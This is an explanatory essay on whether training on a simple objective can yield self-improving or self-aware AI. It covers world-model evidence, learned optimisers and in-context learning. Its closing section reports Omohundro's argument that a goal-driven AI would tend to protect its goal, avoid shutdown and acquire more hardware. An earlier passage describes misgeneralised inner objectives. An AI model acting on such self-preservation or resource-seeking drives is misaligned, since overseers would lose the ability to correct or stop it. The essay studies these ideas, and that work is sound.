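# Can self-improvement and self-awareness emerge from a simple training objective? The arguments, the evidence and the discontinuity objection

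## The question and the terms it uses

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a probability for every word that could come next. Developers train it by running it over enormous amounts of text and correcting its predictions. They now use these models to write code, run experiments and help build later models. Some researchers and executives expect this to lead to systems that improve themselves with little human help and have usable information about what they are and how they work.

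Many people who meet this expectation think it skips a step. Predicting the next word is a narrow task, and the score that training improves has no term for the model itself or for becoming better at improvement. If a system is trained only to guess the next word, it is hard to see how it would become able to examine itself, let alone redesign itself. The question is harder still because "self-improvement" and "self-awareness" each cover several different things. Some are routine engineering, while one, conscious experience, is something nobody knows how to test for in a machine.

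### How training shapes a network

A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and a large model has billions of weights. When the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that the patterns the network detects at every layer come from this adjustment, not from hand-written code.

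What counts as a mistake depends on the training objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down. For a language model in its first stage this is the error in predicting the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Over a text of *T* tokens the error is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for all the weights together and *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Suppose the text runs "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2. That token adds 1.61 to the sum. At a probability of 0.5 it would have added 0.69, and at certainty nothing.

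Gradient descent is the method that lowers this number. For every weight it works out how the error would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here η sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this step over many batches of text. The method includes no lookahead and no design for the finished network. It scores only the output, so any internal arrangement that improves the predictions will do. A one-line objective therefore sets no obvious limit on how complicated the resulting network can be, though it doesn't guarantee anything interesting.

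In pretraining, developers apply this objective to a very large body of text, which produces a base model. A base model continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training covers the later stages that make the model more useful. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a model with 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and code for every stage. Pretraining used 5.5 trillion tokens. Base training as a whole took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 graphics processors, and post-training took about nine days.

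Post-training itself mixes several objectives. Supervised fine-tuning keeps next-token prediction but swaps the general text for chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. Preference training uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer can be a second network that imitates human judgements. It can also be an ordinary program, and *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for that arrangement. The objective is to maximise the average of

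$$v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

in which *v* is the checking program's score for answer *y* to problem *x*. The other term is a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities drift from those of the model it started as, and β sets how heavily that penalty weighs. The method suits mathematics and code, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run a set of tests.

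This objective can also be stated in one line. A base model learns mostly from text that other people wrote, whereas a model under reinforcement learning learns from text it has just produced. Since the score goes to the whole answer, training can strengthen any habit that raises the score, including habits nobody demonstrated. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a model's habits of checking and reconsidering its own work "appeared to emerge organically" during reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward. That is suggestive, but it leaves open whether the reward created those habits or brought out ones the base model had already picked up in pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues note that such experiments usually start from models whose pretraining data are secret, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

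The phrase "trained only to predict text" describes base models, not the assistants that most people use. It can be misleading even for base models. The Olmo team added instructions and worked reasoning to the last part of base training to prepare the model for later training. The objective was still next-token prediction, but the text was no longer a neutral sample of human writing.

A scaffold, or harness, is code outside the network that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. With a scaffold, a model that would otherwise produce text and stop can run a program, read the error message and keep trying for hours.

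### Three things that people call self-improvement

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the technology writer Eryk Salvaggio responds to new estimates that AI is speeding up AI research by asking what exactly the "self" is in self-improvement. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some companies count any contribution by AI to a better model, while others reserve the term for AI that does the work with full autonomy. A company can therefore claim or deny self-improvement without any difference in what its systems do. Under the looser definition, self-improvement is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the stricter definition, under which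 a system must autonomously design and develop its own successor, and says "We are not there yet".

In one kind of self-improvement, a model's weights change because it trains on its own output. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a filter keeps those that reach the right answer, and further training on them makes similar solutions more likely. The model produces the training data, but people wrote the procedure that uses the data to update the weights.

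A system can also rewrite its own code, which in practice nearly always means rewriting its scaffold. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, call this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, because the agent, like anyone else, can inspect and edit a scaffold. Weights are billions of unlabelled numbers that no one can edit by hand the way a programmer edits a file.

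AI can also speed up the research behind its successor by proposing experiments, running them and finding faster algorithms. The system doing the work doesn't change, and the gain appears in a different model months later. "Self" is a loose word for this because it refers to a line of models rather than a single one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explicitly applies "recursive self-improvement" both to an AI that edits its own files and to one that builds a new system, and includes cases in which humans still do almost all the work.

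(Plain revision, where a model drafts an answer, criticises it and writes a better one, often goes under the same name. Nothing carries over to the next task unless someone stores the result in the weights or the scaffold.)

Across all of these runs a distinction that matters more than the choice of component. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write a round of improvement as

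$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}\!\left(X^{(k)};\,\Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

*X* is whatever changes in round *k*, Φ is the feedback, and the "improver" 𝓘 is the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them and keeps some. If *X* gets better while 𝓘 stays the same, the system improves repeatedly but not recursively, as when a model solves more algebra problems after every round of the same filtering. Recursive self-improvement begins when 𝓘 gets better too, so that each round makes the next one more productive. Skill at AI research is a special case because the task is itself improvement, so getting better at the task also makes the improver better to some degree.

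By that standard, most published work is modest. Chen and colleagues sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all study improvement as measured by a fixed, external test. Their sample leans towards recent papers and can't include the leading companies' unpublished work, where any exceptions are most likely.

### Four things that people call self-awareness

In the least demanding sense, self-awareness means having information about oneself. For a model, this may include the fact that it is a language model, who made it, and whether it is currently being trained, tested or used. Researchers call this situational awareness. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a simple test in which a model is told to reply in German if it is an AI and in English if it isn't. A model that replies in German has applied a fact about itself without being asked directly what it is. It may have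 learned that fact from text, just as it learned the capital of France.

Predicting one's own behaviour requires more. An experimenter can ask a model which of two options it would choose, or whether it would answer a certain question correctly, then give it the choice or question and compare the result with the prediction. To succeed, the model needs a self-model, meaning information inside the system about its own properties or likely behaviour. Success need not involve introspection, because a model might predict itself from general knowledge of how models behave, just as people often predict their friends' behaviour correctly. Researchers are therefore interested in privileged access, meaning information about itself that a system has and an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks.

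Detecting internal states is a different ability again. While a network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which are its internal states. In the sense researchers test, a system introspects if it reports one of these states *because of* that state, and not by inference from its earlier outputs or from what it has read. A laptop's battery gauge has this kind of causal link to the battery's charge, whereas a sticker reading "40 per cent" has none, even when it happens to be right.

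The battery gauge also shows why conscious experience should be treated separately. Hardly anyone thinks that a laptop feels its battery running down. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of whether models detect their own internal states, uses a distinction from philosophy between access consciousness (information available for reasoning and report) and phenomenal consciousness (raw subjective experience). Its results could arguably count as evidence for a form of access consciousness, but they do not directly address phenomenal consciousness. Other tests of self-knowledge in language models have the same limit. They measure what a system can represent and report about itself, and no score settles whether the system has subjective experience.

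Some writers rank these abilities in levels. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) has five, from lowest to highest: recognising oneself as an AI, awareness of context, awareness of training, reasoning about how one's outputs affect one's own future, and predicting one's own behaviour. The list is useful, but the definitions don't require this order. For example, a system could predict its own answers well without having any information about how it was made.

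*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) argues that self-improvement depends on a kind of self-awareness. To modify itself completely, a system must be able to recover and use an adequate description of its own workings, and the paper finds only "quasi-introspection" in present models. This requirement looks strongest for a system that alters its own weights or code, and weaker for one that does AI research. Human engineers have built every successful model so far without introspective access to any of them, and an AI that wrote training code for a successor could presumably do the same.

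### Good's argument and the two forms of the objection

The idea of runaway improvement comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Many retellings drop Good's condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Gizmodo).

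Good's argument assumes that the ultraintelligent machine has already been built. He guessed that it would use "vast artificial neural circuitry", which was a good guess for 1965, but he also thought its designers would first need to understand more about the human brain or human thought. Gradient descent on a simple objective requires much less of that understanding. The discontinuity objection concerns whether it can still produce a system able to direct and improve itself. People make this objection in two forms.

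The first form of the objection is that gradual growth on a simple objective will not produce general self-directed behaviour, because a step is missing. On this view, more text and computing power will improve a system's predictions and answers but will never lead it to set out to remake itself. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) states that "No architecture has ever demonstrated sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement." Salvaggio, writing almost a year later and after faster progress, grants that models have become much better at tasks a program can check, such as coding. The objection is that these gains do not show that models are also gaining whatever else they would need to drive their own improvement, and that a closed loop with no fresh variety may decay like the howl between a microphone and a loudspeaker.

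The second form of the objection is that capability will jump, rather than grow gradually, once a system can direct or improve itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", wrote of a "seed AI" that would set off such a process. A discontinuity in this sense is a jump far above the earlier trend, rather than a trend that speeds up. If some measure of capability doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three, progress is accelerating without a discontinuity. An example of a discontinuity would be a measure that doubles yearly for a decade and then rises a thousandfold from one model to the next, which is about ten years of progress at the old rate. Ord notes that if jumps between releases were larger, society would lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

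The two forms lead to opposite attitudes. Someone who believes in the missing step has little reason to fear that pushing present methods further will produce a self-improving system. A long and orderly record of progress should not reassure someone who expects the jump, because the record would look just as orderly the day before it happened.

Both forms of the objection go back to an idea of the mathematician John von Neumann. In the late 1940s, in remarks that Zhang and colleagues quote, he supposed that machines which build other machines have a critical size. Below it each generation is simpler than its parent, and above it the process can become "explosive". Both forms assume some such threshold, but they disagree about whether today's training will lead across it. A long stall in self-directed ability, while scores on narrower tasks kept rising, would favour the missing step. A sudden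 leap in that ability would refute the missing step and favour the jump. Steady progress through partial self-knowledge and partial self-improvement would count against both, but less against the jump, because its defenders can always say the break will come later.

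## How a simple objective produces an internal model of the world

A training objective is a rule for scoring answers, and it doesn't specify what producing a good answer requires. The formula for next-token loss fits on one line because all the complexity of the task is in the text, which covers subjects as different as arithmetic, chess, court cases and broken printers.

### What next-token loss rewards

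A token to which the network gave probability *p* adds −ln *p* to the loss, in units called nats. Suppose the training text contains "23 × 47 = 1081" and, to keep things simple, each digit is one token. A network with no idea of the answer can do no better than spread its probability evenly over the ten digits, which costs ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, each time. Over four digits that comes to

$$-\ln\left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^4 = 4\ln 10 \approx 9.2 \text{ nats}$$

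A network that correctly multiplies to get 1081 and gives each digit a probability of 0.99 has a total loss of 0.04 nats. Training therefore rewards multiplication, although the objective has no term for it.

The network can learn partial methods before it finds the whole one. The product of a number ending in 3 and a number ending in 7 always ends in 1, and a network that has learned only this rule already lowers its loss on the last digit by 2.3 nats. A rough estimate (20 × 50 is 1,000) makes 1 the likely first digit and lowers the loss there by most of another 2.3 nats. Gradient descent can strengthen each of these partial methods because each lowers the loss by itself.

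A network can also lower its loss by memorising. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a large network could store every product. But there are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, most of which appear in no training text, so predicting their products takes a multiplication procedure rather than a stored table. Learning the procedure would lower the loss further, but gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find it. The same is true of any other useful mechanism, including a learned optimiser, which is a network that itself searches for ways to reach some goal.

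### A board learned from lists of moves

Researchers can more easily tell whether a network has learned a procedure or a set of correlations if they study it in a world small enough to know completely. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who holds each square, which has to be worked out by following all the flips.

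The team trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on such lists, using ordinary next-token loss. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and nothing in the input indicated that C4 lies below B4 or that a board existed. After the network had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top guess was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorised games, the team chose one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the network without any game that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent.

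To look for the board inside the network, the researchers used probes. A probe is a small separate classifier that takes in a network's activations and learns to report some fact, in this case whether a given square is empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, while probes on a network with random weights were wrong about 26 per cent of the time. (Even a random network passes on some information about the moves, so the comparison matters.)

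A probe can detect information that the network doesn't use. The team therefore edited the activations partway through a computation until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, then let the network continue. They compared its predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move it included and each legal move it missed. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case with the edit and 2.68 without it. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, averaging 0.06 errors. This last result is the hardest to explain by stored patterns, because the training games contained no such positions.

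Simple linear probes had failed in these experiments, with error rates above 20 per cent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced this failure to the labels. The network encodes a disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, rather than as black or white. With those labels, a linear probe read the board with 99.6 per cent accuracy, and adding a single vector to the activations at each layer could flip a disc in the network's representation of the board. So when researchers fail to find an internal model, they may only have looked for it in the wrong form.

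Later work has strengthened the evidence that models trained on Othello moves represent the board internally. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game. With the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time. With only 2,000 games the rate was between 34 and 77 per cent, so this competence takes a lot of data. In *MetaOthello* (2026), researchers trained networks on several versions of the rules and found that a probe for ordinary Othello could also edit a network's internal board in a variant, with comparable accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether probes could score well without the network tracking flips. Much of a board is predictable that way, because a disc's first colour depends only on whose turn it was. The linear probe closed 92 per cent of the gap between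 that no-flip baseline and a perfect score.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual but incomplete account of these results, in which the network first updates its model of the board and then uses it to predict the legal moves. From about the middle of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the legal moves in an earlier layer than the fully updated board. When few empty squares are left, the network may be able to predict the legal moves with less computation.

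### What a capable agent must contain

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a system must learn a model of its environment. Othello-GPT alone could not establish this, because it is one kind of network trained on one game, and perhaps it just happened to learn a model of the board.

The agent in the proof is a rule that takes in a goal and the history so far and picks an action. Its environment has a finite number of states and offers at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state in full, it can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of what each action leads to never change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals. The agent only has to be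 competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have, where δ is the failure rate. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent was trained or how it works inside.

The method recovers the environment's transition probabilities, each the chance *P* that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, from the agent's behaviour alone. It does this by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot has to push a door 100 times, and the door opens on 30 per cent of pushes. The robot succeeds if it achieves either of two results: the door opens at most *r* times, or it opens more than *r* times. The robot's actions reveal which result it is pursuing. A competent robot will try for "more than" when *r* is 10 and for "at most" when *r* is 60. It switches at 30, the median number of openings, and dividing that by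 100 gives the probability.

An imperfect agent switches less cleanly, and the error in the estimate obeys

$$\text{error} \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the sticky door and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the limit on the error is 0.23 at depth 10, 0.07 at depth 100 and 0.007 at depth 10,000. The limit shrinks towards zero with depth for any failure rate δ below 1, so even an agent that usually fails must encode an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. Rare events are an exception, because an error that is small in absolute terms can be large relative to a tiny probability. An agent can therefore do well without having learned about them.

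At depth 1, where a goal concerns only the next state, the formula gives no limit. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover anything about the probabilities from the behaviour of an agent with only such myopic goals, even a perfect one, because the agent needs to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely it is to work.

The team also tried the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the competence condition. Even so, as the agents mastered deeper goals, the recovered model's average error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the depth, as in the formula.

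The proof shows that the agent's behaviour determines the model, but not that the agent uses a model when it plans, and it covers only environments the agent can fully observe. It also doesn't explain Othello-GPT, which had no multi-step goals. It is more relevant to the agents that developers build from base models with post-training and scaffolds. If such an agent can carry out long and varied tasks, the theorem is a reason to expect that it has a decent model of its surroundings, although real surroundings are much messier than the theorem's.

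### The good regulator theorem

An early version of this idea appeared in Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Its good regulator theorem has influenced cybernetics and cognitive science ever since, but Richens and colleagues think it proves much less than the title claims. Under several strong assumptions, the theorem shows that a regulator which makes its environment as predictable as possible must have one fixed response to each state. Conant and Ashby count this set of responses as the model, even though the response may be the same for every state. A heater stuck at one setting could therefore count as having a model of a cellar where that setting happens to be right, even though the heater carries no information about the cellar.

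*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) adds that the original proof covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". Their own version covers every good regulator, but it shows only that an observer can always interpret one as having beliefs that it updates in response to its senses. Those beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on the observer's choices.

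Control engineering has a related but stricter result, the internal model principle. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) explains that, in linear systems, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of whatever generates them. That result is solid but narrow. Richens and colleagues replace perfect control with competence at many goals, and they recover a set of true probabilities that anyone can check against the environment. A jammed heater would fail their competence condition as soon as the goal changed to a different temperature.

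### When the agent has to work out where it is

Real agents often don't know which situation they are in. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study an agent that sees its current state but not which of several "domains" it is in. The same action can have different effects in different domains, so the agent has to infer the domain from what has happened so far and remember it.

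Suppose that two domains, σ and σ̃, both lead to the same state but require different actions there. An agent that responds only to what it currently sees will behave the same way in both and do badly in at least one. Near-optimal performance in both therefore requires different memory contents on arrival:

$$\mathrm{TV}\left(M_\sigma, M_{\tilde\sigma}\right) \ge 1-\eta_\sigma-\eta_{\tilde\sigma}, \qquad \eta_\sigma=\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_\sigma}\,\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}$$

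TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of memory contents, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. ε_opt is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible score, ε_gap is how much a wrong action at the shared state lowers the score, ρ is the minimum probability of reaching that state, and γ^t is the discount for the time taken to reach it. If the agent always reaches the state, there is no discount for delay, a wrong action lowers the score by 1, and the agent falls short of the best score by at most 0.1, then the distance is at least 0.8.

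ForkWorld is a small test in which a corridor leads to a fork and the goal lies up or down. In half the cases the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent can only find this out by trying one. Agents without memory reached the correct end 19 per cent of the time, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, because contradictory lessons kept them from settling on any choice. Agents with memory reached it 75 to 88 per cent of the time. When these agents first arrived at the fork, a probe could not decode from their activations which version they were in. After they had entered an arm and come back, the probe was right at least 97 per cent of the time.

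Yamin and colleagues also prove that memory can contain a model of what each action will do next, but they have to assume that the memory is already good enough to predict the agent's best score on a set of extra goals that test single steps. This result is weaker than the first one because it follows largely from that assumption. In ForkWorld, the best agent with memory reduced the error in predicting the next position at the fork from 46 to 17 per cent.

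### Good predictions without the law behind them

One objection to this argument is that networks often learn shallow rules, which work on data like the training data and fail elsewhere. The best experimental support for this objection comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025). They trained a transformer, the network design behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets in orbit. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an *R²* above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Every orbit followed Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force is proportional to *m₁m₂/r²*.

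The researchers then trained the network further to output the forces, and had a program search for the formula that best matched the network's outputs. They got a different formula for each sample of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance.

The same team returned to Othello and trained networks on small invented tasks that gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1. They then checked whether a network gave the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board. A transformer already trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 and one without that training scored 0.71, although four other network designs did benefit from the earlier training. When a network had to reproduce the whole board, it often made mistakes that left the set of legal moves unchanged. One would expect this from next-token training,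 because confusing two boards that allow the same moves doesn't increase the loss. These results don't contradict the editing experiments, which show that the network uses a board to choose its moves. But the network doesn't reliably use that board when it learns a new task.

Replies published in 2026 dispute the explanation for these results more than the results themselves. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure on planetary orbits to the input format. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin a random starting vector, so neighbouring positions started out unrelated. Training only partly corrected this, and a network without accurate distances can't learn a law that depends on distance. When the researchers used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training sequences, the network fitted ellipses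 to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newton's forces. Transformers can therefore learn the law. But Kepler's and Newton's models both predict the next position, and it took the researchers' design choices, in addition to the objective, to favour Newton's.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) re-examined another well-known failure. In 2024, Vafa and co-authors had trained a transformer on routes through Manhattan. Its turns were legal 99 per cent of the time, but the street map implied by its mistakes was incoherent, and it did poorly when forced to take detours. Vafa and co-authors concluded that the network was very far from recovering the real map. Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the network and found a faithful map. They could read off 99.6 per cent of the intersections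 with at least 90 per cent accuracy. When they moved the network's encoded position next to the destination, it took the turn that would have finished the trip from there.

They attribute the illegal turns to crowding. The network stores 4,516 intersections as overlapping patterns in a small part of its activations, and on trips much longer than those in training, the signal for the current position weakens until the signal for a wrong intersection can override it. Strengthening the correct signal made illegal turns much less likely. The patterns that overlap most tend to belong to intersections with the same legal turns, just as the Othello networks tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves. In both cases, training to predict the next token produced an internal model that best distinguishes states when their differences affect the next token.

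The objection that prediction yields only surface correlations no longer fits the evidence. It is still useful as a warning about unfamiliar conditions, because a system with an accurate internal model can still act unreliably. An internal model of the surroundings is therefore a poor candidate for the step that, according to the first form of the discontinuity objection, gradual training can't supply.

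These examples don't show a system learning a model of itself. ForkWorld comes closest, because its agents had to remember what their own "up" control did, but that was still a fact about how the environment responded to them. The moves in an Othello transcript don't depend on what kind of network is predicting them, so representing facts about itself would not have helped Othello-GPT lower its next-token loss. A self-model would have to come from training in which facts about the system help to lower the loss or raise the reward.

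## How goals, and a reason to self-improve, could arise from training

Othello-GPT represents the board accurately, but it doesn't play to win. Its training games consisted of random legal moves, so it never had to learn which moves help a player. Much human writing, by contrast, records people pursuing goals.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give an example from the base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a story that the model helped to complete, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it too, and David writes a lukewarm reference. A model that predicts such text well has to track what each character wants and knows. But it doesn't favor either character, and a different opening could lead it to a story in which David is generous.

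A base model can also imitate how people in its training text split a job into steps, check the result and try something else after a failure. Reinforcement learning that rewards completing tasks makes these behaviors much more common.

A scaffold lets a network's outputs affect what it reads next, which they can't do in pretraining because the text is already fixed. If an agent is repairing a program, each edit changes which tests fail, and those failures affect the next edit. From the outside this is goal-directed behaviour, at least for the length of the job, but it doesn't show whether anything inside the network works like a goal.

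### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on how a system works, so a bottle cap is not an optimiser even though it keeps water in a bottle, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. If it produces a network that also searches in this way, that network is a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser.

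The outer objective (the "base objective") is the training objective, which the developers wrote. The inner objective (the "mesa-objective") is whatever the network's own search uses to compare options, and nobody wrote it. Training favours inner objectives that lead to good scores during training, but an inner objective can do this without matching the outer one.

Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching the door in a series of mazes, and every door happens to be red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn exactly the same reward, so training can't tell them apart. In a new maze with blue doors and some red furniture, the second agent will navigate skilfully to the furniture. Its abilities have carried over to the new maze but its objective was never the intended one. (Hubinger and colleagues compare this to humans, whom evolution selected for reproduction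 and who often decide not to have children.)

They also offer a toy model of when training would favour an internal search. The environment has *N* kinds of situation, each needing its own strategy. Training can spend its total effort *P* on ready-made responses, which it has to divide among all *N* situations, or on a search procedure that the network can reuse in every one. If a search of strength *x* costs *f(x)* to build, the best *x* is the one that maximises

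$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Suppose each unit of search strength takes 50 units of training effort. If there are *N* kinds of situation, moving 50 units from ready-made responses to search loses 50/*N* in each situation and gains 1, so search is the better use of effort once there are more than 50 kinds. Real situations overlap, and nobody can measure these quantities in a language model, but this calculation gives a reason to expect fixed rules on narrow tasks and more search on varied ones. For example, simple rules are enough for perfect noughts and crosses, but not for chess. Hubinger and colleagues add that a network trained to predict people, who often plan, may be able to reuse the same mechanisms to do its own planning.

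However, gradient descent may never find such a search. It moves in small steps, each of which has to improve the score, and a half-built search procedure may not improve it at all. This is a technical version of the missing-step objection, and in 2019 Hubinger and colleagues could answer it only with theoretical arguments.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent trained to play *Sokoban*, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can leave a box stuck for good. The agent's designers gave it no planning procedure and no model of the game. Probes found plans in its activations, and when the researchers altered those plans, its moves changed too. The algorithm it had learned strongly resembled bidirectional search, which works forwards from the starting position and backwards from the goal. The plans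 emerged during training along with an ability to benefit from extra computing time. So ordinary training on a simple reward can produce a planner by small steps, although this was a specialised network in a tiny world.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

The best-known candidate for a learned optimiser in language models is in-context learning. If a prompt contains several examples of a task, a model often does the next one better, even though its weights stay fixed. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the network runs a form of gradient descent on the examples while it processes the prompt.

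An attention layer, the central component of a transformer, compares the current token with the others and adds up information from them according to how well they match. Now take a simple model that predicts *y* as a weight times *x*, start the weight at zero and perform one step of gradient descent on *n* examples. Its prediction for a new input is

$$\hat{y}=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_{\text{new}})$$

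A simplified "linear" attention layer can compute exactly this sum without changing any weights. It compares the new input with every example and adds up the answers in proportion to the match. If the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the step size η is 0.4 and the new input is 3, the sum is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6. Gradient descent gets the same result by moving the weight from 0 to 2 and then multiplying it by 3.

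That only proves that a transformer could do this. The team then trained a single linear attention layer on many random regression problems, and it performed identically to one step of gradient descent. After adjustment for equivalent ways of writing the same matrices, its weights matched the hand-constructed ones. But the team had trained it specifically to learn from examples, which isn't how developers train language models. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues therefore used plain next-token prediction in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), with sequences from simulated physical systems whose rules differed from one sequence to the next. Early layers learned to join neighbouring observations, and later layers used these pairs to fit a model of the current sequence by a gradient-based method.

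Researchers still dispute whether real language models do the same. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the hand-built version would need some matrices in a model the size of LLaMA-7B to be more than 99.99 per cent zeros, and the real matrices have far fewer. They also found that the order of the examples affects in-context learning, whereas gradient descent on the whole set averages over the examples, so their order has no effect.

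Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, tested a bolder claim, that in-context learning in full language models resembles fine-tuning. On one of the main measures, untrained networks, which can't learn in context, resembled fine-tuning slightly more than trained ones did. They also objected that gradient descent sends information from later layers back to earlier ones, while a network processing a prompt only passes it forwards. A variant of gradient descent without that backward flow fitted better on most measures, but the scores were still low. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, still describes the mechanism of in-context learning as an open question.

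Even the favourable results concern a modest kind of optimiser, whose inner objective is to fit the current sequence and whose fitted model disappears when the sequence ends. They show that next-token training can produce an optimisation process that nobody designed, but they are not evidence of goals about the outside world.

### Why a goal could be a reason to self-improve

A system could pursue a goal very well without ever trying to improve itself. The classic argument for expecting self-improvement is in *The basic AI drives*, where the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves unless something counteracts the tendency.

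In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro applies the argument to a chess robot that takes whatever actions are most likely to win it games. Better code would help in every later game, so the robot has a strong reason to change its own software. A bad change could hurt it in all those games, so it also has a reason to study itself first. If a change replaced its goal, its future self would stop playing chess, which is a bad result under its current goal. The robot therefore has a reason to protect that goal and, by similar reasoning, to avoid being switched off and to acquire more hardware. These are instrumental goals, and much the same argument would apply to a robot with a different task, such as folding laundry.

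Omohundro allows three exceptions to goal protection. The goal might refer to its own stored contents, it might take up so much storage that deleting parts of it is worthwhile, or the system might gain from really coming to value retaliation, because that would make its threats credible. He considers the first two unlikely in practice.

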